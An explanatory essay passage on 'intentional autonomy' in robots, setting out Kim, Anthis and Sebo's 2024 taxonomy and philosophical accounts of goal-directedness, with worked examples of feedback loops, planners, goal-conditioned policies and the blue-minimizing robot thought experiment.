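# Intentional autonomy in robots: having a goal, knowing it, and reaching it by accident

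## The definition and where it comes from

Intentional autonomy is the degree to which a robot takes part in its own behaviour through a goal while it is running. Three researchers introduced the term in 2024 in human-robot interaction, the field that studies how people and robots deal with one another. Most researchers in that field use "autonomy" to mean the absence of a human operator. A robot can have that kind of autonomy without the intentional kind, because it can run for days with no operator and no goal.

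Three robots show the difference. Each starts in a room with a charger. The wanderer moves at random and, given enough time, bumps into the charger. The light-follower has fixed wiring that steers it towards a lamp hanging above the charger. The planner stores the charger's location, computes a route and drives along it. All three end up charging without anyone using a remote control.

All three robots reached the charger without an operator, so the difference between them must lie in how they got there. The planner was going to the charger on purpose, if any robot ever goes anywhere on purpose. The wanderer was not, since it could just as easily have rolled into a cupboard. The light-follower is harder to classify because it reliably heads for the lamp, but nothing inside it obviously represents a charger.

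### A review of 500 papers

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) wrote *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* to sort out the meanings of "autonomy", a word their field was using loosely. They were motivated partly by two studies that seemed to conflict. In one, more robot autonomy led people to trust the robot more, and in the other it led them to trust it less. They suggest that both results can be right, because the first study appears to have measured how little humans intervened and the second how capable the robot's reasoning was. In a post of the same title, Anthis (2024) credits Kim with leading the project, which drew on philosophy as well as robotics.

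The team searched two conferences (HRI and RO-MAN) and two journals (the *International Journal of Social Robotics* and *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction*). They took every item up to the end of July 2023 with a word beginning "auton" in its title, abstract or keywords, and dropped 262 that were not full research articles. That left 500 papers. Of these, 238 used autonomy only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle", without defining it. Another 16 mentioned robot autonomy only when summarising earlier work, and 11 dealt only with human autonomy. The remaining 235 defined robot autonomy, 98 explicitly and 137 implicitly.

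Kim and colleagues sorted those 235 into six forms of autonomy, which make up their taxonomy:

- Operational autonomy (178 papers) is the degree to which human operators stay out of the robot's operation at runtime, meaning the period in which the robot is operating as opposed to when people design, train or program it.
- Intentional autonomy (3 papers) is the degree of the robot's own goal-oriented involvement at runtime.
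- Shared autonomy (49 papers) is the degree to which operator and robot both take an intentional part, as when a person sets the direction and speed of a robotic arm that carries out the picking movements itself.
- Non-deterministic autonomy (18 papers) is the degree to which people leave the robot's behaviour unspecified before runtime, so that "navigate to the goal" gives more of it than a list of metres and turns.
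- Cognitive autonomy (34 papers) is the degree to which the robot takes cognitive action, such as making decisions or reasoning about right and wrong.
- Physical autonomy (4 papers) is the degree to which the robot takes physical action, which a cage reduces and a means of recharging extends.

These counts add up to more than 235 because a single paper could contain several forms of autonomy. Operational autonomy appears in about 76% of the papers with a definition and intentional autonomy in just over 1%. The smaller figures are less certain than they look. Four researchers read 40 papers together to agree on a procedure, then one person classified each of the other 460 and consulted the rest only on ambiguous cases. The team also developed its categories while reading. A different reader might have found six intentional papers, or one, but no plausible reclassification would close the gap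 with the 178 operational papers. When roboticists in this field define autonomy, they nearly always define it as the absence of a human.

### A goal inside the older definition

In *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) proposed a scale running from teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot from a distance, to full autonomy. In their definition, an autonomous robot senses its environment, plans on the basis of what it senses, and acts "with the intent of reaching some task-specific goal", all without external control. People may give the robot this goal, or the robot may create it.

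One of the field's standard definitions therefore already included intent. Kim and colleagues list it as an example of operational autonomy, presumably because it ends with a condition about external control. They cite the same paper again under cognitive autonomy, for the ability to set and achieve goals. Their lists of terms associated with intentional and cognitive autonomy both include "goal". The count of three thus reflects how rarely roboticists have treated a goal as what makes a robot autonomous, and understates how often they have had goals in mind.

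The 2024 taxonomy separates the intent to reach a goal from the lack of outside control. The definition by Beer and colleagues combines the two, which makes a robot with only one of them hard to classify. The wanderer, for example, runs without external control, so it looks autonomous, but it intends nothing, so it fails the definition. Under the taxonomy, it has full operational autonomy and no intentional autonomy.

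The separation between operational and intentional autonomy also has roots outside robotics. Kim and colleagues surveyed how other disciplines use the word "autonomy" and found two main ideas of human autonomy: independence, which is freedom from external control, and self-determination, which is control from within over one's own actions and choices. They model operational autonomy on independence and associate intentional autonomy with self-determination, because it concerns what goes on inside the robot. Intentional autonomy requires less than some philosophical accounts of self-determination do. On those accounts, a person must be able to step back from a desire and endorse or reject it, whereas a robot can have a high degree of intentional autonomy without ever questioning its goal.

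### Two axes

Kim and colleagues draw operational and intentional autonomy as the two axes of a graph. The horizontal axis shows human disinvolvement, a term they chose so that "high" would mean more autonomy on both axes. The vertical axis shows robot involvement. Many earlier models used a single line because they treated involvement as a fixed total split between human and robot, so if the human contributes 90%, the robot contributes 10%. On the graph, the two amounts vary independently.

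A teleoperated robot is low on both axes because the operator does everything, and without one the robot would stand idle. A drone swarm also has a human closely involved, so it is equally low in operational autonomy, but it is high on the vertical axis because the robots are heavily involved too. A single scale of human involvement would put these two systems at the same point. The wandering robot is in the opposite corner from the swarm because nobody operates it and it has no goal of its own. Nanavati, Walker and colleagues (2022) built the real robot behind this example, described in *Not All Who Wander Are Lost*. It roamed the hallways of an academic building for four days and depended on people to put it back on its charger.

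Shared autonomy is the region of the graph where the human and the robot both intentionally contribute to what happens, so it does not need its own axis. It is highest where their contributions are closest to equal.

All three charger robots belong at the far right of this graph because none has an operator, so they differ only in height. The wanderer is at the bottom, and the planner is well above it. The light-follower's height depends on how one reads the definition.

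### The definition, clause by clause

The short form of the definition is "the degree of robot goal-oriented involvement" at runtime. Kim and colleagues recognise that "involvement" alone would be empty, because every robot, including the wanderer and even a teleoperated machine, carries out its own behaviour and is in that sense involved in it. The definition therefore depends on "goal-oriented", which they take to require both that the robot is oriented towards a particular goal and that it has knowledge of that goal.

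The first condition concerns direction. Without it, they write, chance or the robot's surroundings, such as the wind or passers-by, determine its behaviour. Highly intentional robots behave non-randomly, but non-random behaviour is not enough to show intentional autonomy. A toy that drives in a perfect circle, for example, is not heading for anything. The goal must also be a particular one. In the taxonomy, a robot can therefore have cognitive autonomy without intentional autonomy, because it might reason about the world in complex ways with no specific goal.

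The second condition, knowledge, is less demanding than it sounds. A robot knows its goal, as opposed to achieving it accidentally, when it has "the necessary internal representation to stay targeted at the goal". An internal representation is a state inside the robot that stands for something, as the planner's stored location stands for the charger's actual location. "Stay targeted" implies that this state must keep the robot directed at the goal over time. If someone carries the planner to the far side of the room, it can compute a new route from there because the stored location has not changed.

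A robot can meet either condition without meeting the other. If an engineer gives the wanderer a map with the charger marked on it but never connects the map to the wheels, the robot contains a representation of the charger and still wanders. Storing information about an outcome is therefore not enough unless that information helps steer the robot. The light-follower stays on target without any stored location. Whether it knows its goal depends on how one reads the word "necessary". One could argue that it has everything necessary, and so knows its goal, because it needs no representation to stay on target. One could equally argue that knowledge requires a representation, which the robot lacks. Kim and her co-authors describe the wanderer as having no purpose or internal representation behind its movements, and this contrast favours the second reading but does not settle the question.

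The phrase "as opposed to accidentally achieving it" is also odd because it merges two contrasts that are usually separate: knowing something versus being ignorant of it, and doing something on purpose versus by accident. The definition seems to exclude a robot that knows its goal but reaches it by accident. People often do this. A man looking for the station may take a wrong turn and come out in front of it anyway, even though he knew his goal all along.

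Kim and colleagues state explicitly that intentional autonomy requires no specific mental faculties such as self-awareness or agency, only that the robot know its goal in the sense just given. By agency they must mean something richer than the weak sense of the word, in which an agent is any system that takes action. They say this weak sense is the most common outside their field, and the wanderer already meets it. They treat free will as even more remote, and note that few people would credit any current robot with it.

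Their example of high intentional autonomy is a robot that plays a game well by evaluating the state of the game and selecting the actions that give it the best chance of winning. In terms of the definition, winning is the particular goal, the choice of moves is oriented towards it, and the robot must have some way of scoring positions by how close they bring it to a win. Nothing in the example suggests that the robot enjoys winning or is aware of itself as a player.

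Fixing a robot's behaviour in advance also need not lower its intentional autonomy. Kim and colleagues describe a robot whose makers specified its behaviour extensively before runtime, and which still navigates to a set location despite competing rewards. They rate it low in non-deterministic autonomy and high in intentional autonomy. This fits the planner, whose programmers may have written every line of its route-finding method. The definition concerns how the robot works while running, not the history of its program.

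### Intention and intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality," a noun related to "intentional," for something other than having an intention. An intention is a state of aiming at an action or outcome, or of being committed to it, as when someone intends to catch the noon train. Intentionality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, is the power of mental states to be about things or to stand for them. The belief that the train leaves at noon has intentionality, and so does the fear of missing it, though neither is an intention. Words and pictures can have it too when people use them to convey what they think. The encyclopedia traces the noun to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. Aiming is also the natural metaphor for intention, so the two ideas are easy to confuse.

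Intentions have intentionality because an intention is always about what one intends. Many other kinds of state have it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intentions differ from beliefs and desires in their special role in bringing about action. The encyclopedia's entry on intention describes deep disagreement over whether an intention is at bottom a mental state that explains what people do.

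Intentional autonomy is named after intention, but its definition draws on both intention and aboutness. Being oriented towards a goal involves aiming at it, while knowing the goal involves having an internal representation that is about it. The map that nobody connected to the robot's wheels, for example, is about the charger, at least for the engineer who drew it, but it comes with no intention to go there.

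The definition is only a few sentences long and leaves many of its terms unexplained. It doesn't say how to recognise that an unfamiliar robot is oriented towards a goal before it has reached anything, or how to tell a state that represents the goal from wiring that merely works. It is also unclear how much knowledge "knowing" implies, and how much of human intention remains without self-awareness. "Accidentally" needs its own definition, because a robot can have a goal and still reach it by luck. Kim and colleagues describe degrees of intentional autonomy and represent them on a vertical axis, but they give no procedure for measuring them, and their two conditions seem to be ones a robot either meets or fails. A broader doubt is that an observer may be reading the goal into the machine, as people do when they say that water seeks its own level. Another is that people build and instruct every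 robot, so the planner's goal may not be its own.

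## Being oriented towards a goal

A robot is oriented towards a goal when its behaviour tends to reach a particular outcome and corrects for disturbances along the way. A toy car aimed at the charger will probably get there, but it won't correct its course if nudged, so it meets only the first condition. The light-follower meets both. Because the definition concerns only behaviour, a robot can satisfy it without any internal representation of the outcome.

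Engineers and philosophers have been looking for a way to recognise this kind of behaviour since the 1940s.

### Purpose as feedback

The classic account of goal-directed behaviour is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. The paper classifies behaviour by how an object and its surroundings affect each other, and deliberately ignores how the object works inside. It calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal, in this account, is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. For the light-follower, that condition is being under the lamp.

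They conceded that the phrase "may be interpreted" is vague and used examples to narrow it. A clock serves its makers' purpose, but its movement has no final condition to reach. A gun can also serve a purpose, but it can just as well be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because pursuing a target is part of how it works. A machine's behaviour can therefore lack a purpose even when its designers had one.

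The torpedo has negative feedback, which the gun lacks. In negative feedback, the margin of error (how far the object is from the goal) controls what the object does next, in a way that reduces the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they then describe purposeful behaviour without it. One example is a frog's strike at a fly, which is too fast for the frog to correct midway, although the frog sees the fly before it strikes. Their other example is a machine set to run into a light that it cannot sense. This machine, like the toy car, is not oriented towards a goal in the sense used here, although it may hit the light.

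### One correction, in numbers

Suppose the light-follower has a light sensor on each side of its front. When the lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, and the wiring drives the right wheel faster, which turns the robot left. The heading error is the angle between the direction the robot faces and the direction of the lamp.

If the error is 40 degrees and the wiring turns the robot by half the error in each cycle, the robot first turns 20 degrees, which leaves an error of 20. It then turns 10 degrees, which leaves 10, and then 5, which leaves 5. If someone now kicks the robot 30 degrees further off course, the error rises to 35 and the next turn cuts it to 17.5. The difference in brightness between the two sensors determines how far the robot turns, without any part of the robot calculating these angles.

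In general, if *e* is the error and the robot turns by *k* times *e*, the new error is (1 − *k*) × *e*. This treats the lamp's direction as fixed during each turn, which is roughly true while the lamp is far away. The error shrinks only if *k* is between 0 and 2:

| Turn as a multiple of the error | Start | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles | After 3 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40° | 20° | 10° | 5° |
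| 1.5 | 40° | −20° | 10° | −5° |
| 2.5 | 40° | −60° | 90° | −135° |

A minus sign means that the robot has turned too far and the lamp is now on its other side. In the last row, each correction produces a larger error than the one it was meant to fix. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that fails this way, swinging more and more widely until it misses its target. They compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum whose hand shakes harder as a glass of water nears the mouth. To be oriented towards a goal, a robot therefore needs a feedback loop that reduces the error.

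### Persistence and plasticity

Later writers looked for signs of goal-directedness that did not depend on a particular mechanism. Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel developed the best-known pair, persistence and plasticity. In Nagel's version, as Bedau describes it in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, a system's behaviour is plastic with respect to a goal if it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if, within limits, it adjusts to whatever threatens to stop it from reaching the goal. Nagel's standard example is the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys adjust how much water they remove, and the muscles how much they release, as the level changes.

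The light-follower passes both tests. It finds the lamp whether it starts 40 degrees off to the left or 70 to the right, and it recovers from the kick. The phrase "within limits" is needed because a wardrobe between the robot and the lamp would stop it.

*Agency as Internal Control* (2024) defines the same two features in terms of a trajectory instead of an end state. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that path from different starting points. This version suits a patrol robot that follows a line around a building and has no final destination. The chapter explicitly states that goal-directedness in this sense does not require intentionality.

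In *Freedom and purpose in biology*, McShea (2016) argues that a goal-directed thing is partly free to wander under local influences and partly directed by a larger field around it, and that persistence and plasticity appear when the two are in balance. For the light-follower, the field would be the lamp's light. The robot would have no direction with the lamp off, and if it ran on rails it could not stray and would have nothing to correct. If McShea is right, orientation comes in degrees, as Kim and colleagues need it to. But it would be greatest somewhere between freedom and control, so a designer could not always increase it by controlling the robot more tightly.

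### A torpedo, a thermostat and a ball

A homing torpedo easily passes this test because it follows the ship when the ship turns and can begin its run from many positions. A torpedo that only runs straight fails for the same reason as the toy car.

A thermostat also passes this test, although nothing travels anywhere. Suppose it switches a heater on below 19°C and off above 21°C. If an open window cools the room to 16°C, the heater runs until the room is back at 21°C. It would do the same from 12°C. At 28°C, the thermostat can only keep the heater off until the room cools, so it can only correct temperatures that are too low.

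The ball is the troublesome case. Released anywhere on the side of a bowl, it rolls to the bottom, and if someone flicks it up the side, it rolls down again. It is as plastic and persistent as the torpedo, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem because pendulums and countless other things that settle into a resting state raise it as well. Nagel saw the difficulty himself and added a requirement that independent variables govern the system. Bedau tests six readings of that requirement and rejects them all:

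- Requiring two independent variables admits a pendulum on a rubber band, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity.
- Requiring two independent restoring forces admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath.
- Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood separately.
- Requiring the disturbing and restoring forces to be independent excludes most real goal-directed systems, since their job is to match one to the other.
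- Requiring the system's own structure to produce this match fits the governor on a steam engine, which loses control of the speed if someone disconnects it. But a bowl also stops returning the ball if someone smashes it.
- Requiring an indirect causal connection between the disturbance and the correction invites ever more elaborate pendulums, including one whose length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge.

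Bedau concludes that the ball is not goal-directed because its behavior lacks value. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and the governor benefits the people who use the engine, but the ball's return to the bottom of the bowl need not benefit anyone. When people use the ball and bowl to check whether a surface is stable, the arrangement becomes part of a goal-directed system, even though the ball moves in the same way.

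Bedau's view fits many ordinary judgements, but it has an awkward result for robots. If everyone abandons the building and the light-follower keeps steering to its lamp, its movements no longer benefit anyone, so it would apparently stop being goal-directed even though its wiring and path are unchanged. A condition on what a robot does at runtime should not depend on whether anyone is left to benefit.

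Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude the ball more simply. They count behaviour as purposeful only if it is active, meaning that the object supplies the energy, and the ball gets its energy from gravity and from whoever flicked it. This is not a complete answer either, because one of Bedau's pendulums swings above a battery-powered electromagnet, so the apparatus supplies some of its own energy. But no part of that apparatus senses how far the bob is from rest and releases power accordingly, as a part of the torpedo, the thermostat and the light-follower each does. Whether a sensed error controls a power supply is a workable test for robots, even if it would not satisfy a philosopher who wants one definition to cover tadpoles as well.

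### Goals that are missed, absent or ambiguous

A torpedo that runs out of fuel before it reaches a ship was surely still heading for the ship, so behaviour can be goal-directed without reaching its goal. Orientation is therefore usually treated as a tendency. The torpedo would have hit the ship with more fuel, and it would have turned if the ship had turned. This account handles bad luck better than bad construction. If someone swaps the light-follower's wires, it turns away from the lamp, settles in the darkest corner, and returns there whenever anyone moves it. Bedau objects to the behavioural approach because it implies that a malfunctioning system is directed at the wrong goal. However, this may be the right result for a definition of what a robot does at runtime, since the rewired robot is heading for the dark whatever its builder intended.

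The goal object may also not exist. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. The stream cannot send the fish any signals, so feedback from the goal cannot explain why the fish is heading there. Similarly, if someone removes the charger while the planner is on its way, the planner carries on to an empty patch of floor. A defender of the behavioural account can redescribe the goal as something that does exist, such as that patch of floor, but then the planner counts as heading for a place and not for a charger. Okasha thinks the problem of nonexistent goals defeats any definition by feedback alone.

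A third difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. The light-follower ends up under the lamp, at the charger, in the brightest part of the room and with equal light on both sensors, and any of these could be its goal, judging by its ordinary behaviour. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Wright thought their goal was constant light, which experimenters can confirm with artificial lamps, and that the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the real benefit is more likely to be something like escaping predators, but he accepts that a behaviour's goal can differ from its benefit. In a similar test on the robot, someone could move the lamp two metres away from the charger. The light-follower goes to the lamp, which rules out the charger as its goal. This test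 can't distinguish "reach the brightest spot" from "reach the lamp", though, and a further test would leave further candidates.

Okasha concludes that behaviour heavily underdetermines the goal, and that anyone who wants goal-directedness to be a real property should look for an inner representation of the goal. This suggests that there may be more to having a goal than orientation. Orientation is still useful, because an observer can know that a robot is correcting its course without knowing the best description of where it is going.

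### How the wandering robot moved

The hallway robot built by Nanavati and colleagues was a small commercial model called Kuri. It moved less arbitrarily than Kim and colleagues suggest when they describe it as exploring arbitrarily "with no directionality".

The robot Kuri could not determine its location in the building because its laser sensor reached only about 2.3 metres, while some hallways were 40 metres long with few distinguishing features. The researchers first tried to make it wander by having it travel three metres and then choose a new direction at random. They stopped using random directions because Kuri shuttled back and forth over the same few metres and got stuck.

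In the final system, Kuri kept a map of its immediate surroundings that assigned penalties to obstacles. From 24 evenly spaced directions, it chose the one with the lowest obstacle penalty and, in a tie, the one closest to its previous heading. It followed that direction until something blocked it, then chose again. If it had not moved a metre in thirty seconds, it ran a fixed routine of clearing the map and rotating, reversing, and turning left and right. With these rules, it covered all of the floor's roughly 370 metres of hallway.

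A robot that prefers its previous heading and leaves it only for obstacles has a direction but no destination. It also returns to certain outcomes after a disturbance, namely staying clear of obstacles and continuing to move. When a person stepped in front of it, the robot would choose a clearer direction at its next comparison. When it got stuck, too little progress triggered the recovery routine, so the shortfall served as a margin of error that controlled what the robot did next. Both outcomes pass the tests that the light-follower passes.

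Charging is harder to classify. Kuri could not find its charger, so when its battery fell below set levels, its software sent a researcher a request to put it there. This happened 12 times over 32 hours of operation, and the battery never ran out. Kuri detected the low battery and sent the message, but a person had to move it to the charger. Whether Kuri was oriented towards being charged depends on whether the helper counts as part of its surroundings, as a lamp does, or as an operator making up for something it lacks. The help is also hard to reconcile with Kuri's full score for operational autonomy, as are the researchers' checks of its camera feed every few hours and their four rescues of it from a ledge.

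Kuri also had the job of photographing the building for people working from home. When its software detected a view that users might like, the robot stopped, turned its head to centre the interesting part and took the picture. Nanavati and colleagues call this Kuri's goal. But they also write that the system cannot perform goal-directed motion, and they enter "No" under goals in their comparison of navigation methods. These statements are compatible if the last two concern only where the robot drives.

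Kuri thus had no destination, but it did have at least one goal. This is consistent with the definition because Kim and colleagues say that a wandering robot lacks intentional autonomy *if* it attaches no purpose or internal representation to its wandering. A clearer real example of wandering without a purpose is an earlier robot by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which picked a new direction at random every ten seconds, according to Nanavati and colleagues.

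### Vacuums that bounced

Early Roomba vacuum cleaners drove straight until they hit a wall, turned roughly as a bouncing ball would, and drove on. Given enough time, they covered the room from any starting point, even if someone picked them up halfway through and put them down elsewhere. An observer who checked only the floor at the end might conclude that the vacuum was oriented towards covering it.

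However, the bounce rule doesn't respond to which parts of the floor have been covered. A vacuum that has crossed the same rug nine times and missed the space under the table is no more likely to head for the table. It covers the floor much as the wanderer finds the charger, by moving around for long enough. The designers' goal was clean floors, and the vacuum serves that goal without being oriented towards it, just as the clock serves its purpose. Getting away from walls is different, because hitting one changes what the vacuum does next.

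Kim and colleagues put a robot vacuum and a wandering robot at separate points on their graph. This makes sense if the vacuum keeps track of the areas it has cleaned and drives to the rest. If the vacuum only bounces around, the two points should be close together. The wandering robot Kuri, which chooses among 24 directions and prefers the way it was already going, may even be more oriented towards a goal than that vacuum.

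### Why orientation cannot separate the light-follower from the planner

If someone kicks the planner 30 degrees off course, it turns back, just as the light-follower does. It also reaches the charger from any corner of the room. The two robots show equal persistence and plasticity, and their paths across an open floor might be identical.

Researchers disagree about such cases partly because they use "goal-directed" to mean different things. Okasha points out that Nagel and others of his generation would call an insect's flight towards a light goal-directed. Many who study animal minds use the same flight as their example of behaviour that is not goal-directed, because they reserve the term for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of the goal.

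Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguish behaviour that predicts a target's movement from behaviour that doesn't. An amoeba follows a moving source to where it is now, while a cat runs to where the mouse is about to be. The distinction doesn't help here, because the robot's charger is bolted to the floor and there is no movement to predict.

If someone moves the lamp, the light-follower goes to the lamp and the planner goes to the charger. This shows only that they are oriented towards different things. An engineer could replace the light sensors with a pair tuned to a radio beacon inside the charger, and the fixed wiring would then steer the robot to the charger wherever the lamp was. The robot would still have no stored location or route. To tell it from the planner, someone has to look at how each machine works inside, which Rosenblueth and colleagues chose to leave out.

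## Holding a goal as an internal representation

The planner differs from the beacon-following robot because it stores a location and uses it to work out where to drive. Physically, the stored location is just a pattern of charges in a memory chip, like many others in the robot. It represents a goal because of what it stands for and how the planner uses it.

The charger's stored location represents the robot being at the charger, an outcome that may not exist yet. The planner compares that outcome with the robot's present position and uses the difference to choose a route. The route controls the wheels, so the stored location guides what the robot does. The battery may die on the way, leaving the goal unmet, or someone may have moved the charger, making the stored location wrong.

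The planner's single stored location can be false as a record of where the charger is, or unmet as a goal if the robot doesn't get there. Engineers can separate the record from the goal by giving the robot a map of the charger, the door and the sink, plus an entry that names its destination. If the map is wrong, the robot drives to the wrong place while still aiming for the charger, but its goal changes only if someone changes the destination entry, for example to "door".

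Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006) define a goal as an anticipatory internal representation of a state of the world, with the potential and the function of governing behaviour towards that state. The word "potential" allows for dormant goals. For example, a robot with a full battery can store the charger's location for hours without going there.

### Represented goals and mere functions

Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, calls a system "goal-directed" if a represented goal regulates it and "goal-oriented" if its behaviour merely serves an end. A system that only links stimuli to responses is goal-oriented, because its behaviour is useful but nothing inside it represents what the behaviour is for.

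This clashes with the vocabulary of Kim and colleagues. Their "goal-oriented involvement" requires the robot to know its goal through an internal representation, which puts it close to what Castelfranchi calls goal-directed. The systems Castelfranchi calls "goal-oriented" would fail Kim and colleagues' second condition. Castelfranchi's usage has also varied, since the 2006 definition calls actions "goal-oriented" when they aim at a specific state of the world.

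Castelfranchi's *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (2022) explains how behaviour can serve an end that nothing inside the system represents. A behaviour has a function when one of its effects feeds back and makes it persist or recur, whether or not anyone intended or understood that effect. Tools also have functions, because people make them for a purpose. The bouncing vacuum cleaner's function is to clean floors, and people keep buying it because it does, but nothing inside it represents a clean floor.

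He also distinguishes goals from expectations, which are easy to confuse because both represent something that hasn't happened yet. A system can follow a rule that pairs a condition with an action and an expected result. A driver who brakes out of habit expects the car to slow down, but the red light, not the expectation, triggered the braking. A system acting on a goal first compares the goal with the world and looks for an action only if they don't match. An expectation can still shape later behaviour, because the system strengthens rules whose expected results come true.

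Castelfranchi argues that a system with a represented goal is autonomous from its surroundings in a way that a stimulus-response system isn't, because its response to a stimulus depends on whether its goal is satisfied. For example, a robot planning a route to its charger drives through an open doorway if the charger is on the other side and ignores the doorway if not.

### Three ways to build one

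The simplest goal representation is a set point, the value that a controller is designed to maintain. If *r* is the set point, *y* the measured value and *K* a positive number, a basic controller produces an output of *K* × (*r* − *y*). Suppose a heating controller has a set point of 20°C and supplies 100 watts for each degree of error. In a room at 16°C it supplies 400 watts, and at 19°C it supplies 100. The set point remains 20°C throughout, although the room hasn't reached that temperature.

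A planner stores a goal state and searches for actions that lead to it. For example, a robot might be in cell 4 of a seven-cell corridor, with its charger in cell 7. The planner can label each cell with its number of steps from the charger, so cell 7 gets 0, cell 6 gets 1, and so on. The robot moves to cell 5, labelled 2, instead of cell 3, labelled 4, because cell 5 has the lower label. In a building with walls and loops, the same method takes the robot around obstacles, even when it first has to move away from the charger.

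Many robots with learned behavior use a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action *a*. An ordinary policy, π(*a*|*s*), bases these probabilities on the state *s*, the robot's current situation. A goal-conditioned policy, π(*a*|*s*,*g*), also takes a goal *g* as input. The table shows invented probabilities of moving right from cell 4, for a goal-conditioned policy and for an ordinary policy trained only to reach cell 7.

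| Policy | Someone wants the robot in cell 7 | Someone wants the robot in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| With a goal input, π(*a*\|*s*,*g*) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Without a goal input, π(*a*\|*s*) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

As long as the destination is cell 7, a policy with a goal input and one without it can behave identically in every state, but only the first has an input for specifying a different destination.

However, the notation doesn't show whether a trained network represents a goal. A network with a goal input may have learned to ignore it, so that π(*a*|*s*,*g*) is the same for every *g*. Even without a goal input, a network may have developed an internal state that guides its actions as a goal input would, and researchers can look for such a state by experimenting on the network.

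### The editing test

In all three designs, changing only the stored goal changes what the system does. Raising the heating controller's set point from 20°C to 24°C in a room at 16°C doubles the error from 4 degrees to 8, so the output rises from 400 watts to 800. Changing the planner's goal from cell 7 to cell 1 changes the label on cell 5 to 4 and the label on cell 3 to 2, so the robot turns left. Changing *g* reduces the goal-conditioned policy's probability of moving right from 0.95 to 0.05.

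Researchers can therefore test for a goal representation by changing only the stored goal and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes to match. If a state represents an outcome and steers the robot towards it, then making that state represent a different outcome should steer the robot towards the new one instead.

If a robot's behaviour follows an edit to its goal representation, the robot should be directed towards the new outcome as it was towards the old one. A change in behaviour isn't enough, because pulling out the battery also changes behaviour. Suppose a machine has two fixed driving routines, one that usually ends at the charger and one that usually ends at the door. Flipping a switch between them sends the machine somewhere else, but a nudge makes either routine miss its usual endpoint, because the switch selects a sequence of movements and doesn't represent a destination.

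The test also separates goals from expectations. Suppose a robot has the rule "if the lamp is on the left, turn left and expect more light", and someone changes the expectation to "less light". The robot still turns left the next time, because the lamp's position triggers the turn. It may abandon the rule after the expectation fails enough times, so the test has to be done before any learning.

A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. The goal may be dormant: editing a robot's recharging goal, for example, may change nothing until its battery runs low. A policy trained on five goals may fail when the edit sets a sixth. The goal may also be spread across so many parts of a network that changing any one of them does little.

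The wanderer has no goal representation to edit. Even if it carries the unconnected map from earlier, moving the charger's mark anywhere on that map won't change how the robot wanders.

The light-follower has no stored goal to edit either. Moving the lamp changes the room, and swapping the wires rebuilds the steering mechanism. The robot compares its present left and right readings, but neither reading represents an outcome. The planner passes the test because changing its stored location to the door makes it go to the door from anywhere in the room.

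### The blue-minimizing robot

The blogger Scott Alexander described a harder case in his 2011 thought experiment *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. The robot moves forward and sweeps its surroundings with a camera. If the blue in the image passes a threshold, it stops, fires a laser at the blue area and moves on. Anyone watching would say that its goal is to rid the world of blue things.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. Every time the robot enters, it ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, with no effect. If someone fits the robot with a lens that inverts colours, it shoots at yellow objects and doesn't try to remove the lens. Alexander also adds a side module with human-level intelligence that understands holograms and knows the robot is failing, but the module doesn't control the laser, so the robot keeps firing. The people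 who built the robot had the goal of reducing blue, but Alexander concludes that the robot itself isn't minimising anything and calls it a "behavior-executor".

His view is consistent with the editing test. If an engineer changes the stored colour from blue to red, the robot starts shooting red things, but the edit changes what makes the robot fire, not an outcome that it tries to bring about. After a shot, the robot never checks whether any blue or red has gone. The colour setting would represent a goal if the robot compared the amount of colour left with the amount it was aiming for and acted to reduce the difference.

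The hologram is weaker evidence than Alexander's presentation suggests. A commenter on the post imagines a robot that behaves identically but models the world as a grid of coloured cells. It predicts that shooting a blue cell will always change the cell's colour, and it ranks worlds with fewer blue cells higher. This robot represents an outcome, but it will also keep shooting at the hologram because its model of the world is wrong. So the failure alone can't show that Alexander's robot has no goal, and that conclusion depends on his description of the program.

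We could tell the two robots apart by correcting their information. If the grid-modelling robot learned that shots don't remove holograms, it would have no reason to fire at one and might look for something that works. Alexander's robot already has the correct information in its side module, but that information doesn't affect its behaviour.

The lens is less convincing as evidence. A robot that wanted less blue and understood what the lens did would have reason to protect its camera, but a robot can have a goal without understanding that much. The planner has a goal even though it wouldn't stop anyone from overwriting its stored location.

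### R1 and the second brick

*Attention as a Minimal Criterion of Intentionality in Robots* (Kopp and Gärdenfors, 2001) describes R1, a real robot with a similar problem. R1 is an arm with a gripper that picks Lego bricks off a moving conveyor belt. One camera watches the belt and moves the arm sideways towards a brick. A second camera, next to the gripper, matches its image to stored views of the brick, each of which triggers a particular rotation of the wrist. The two vision systems are electronically separate and coordinate only through the arm's movement, which brings the brick into the second camera's view.

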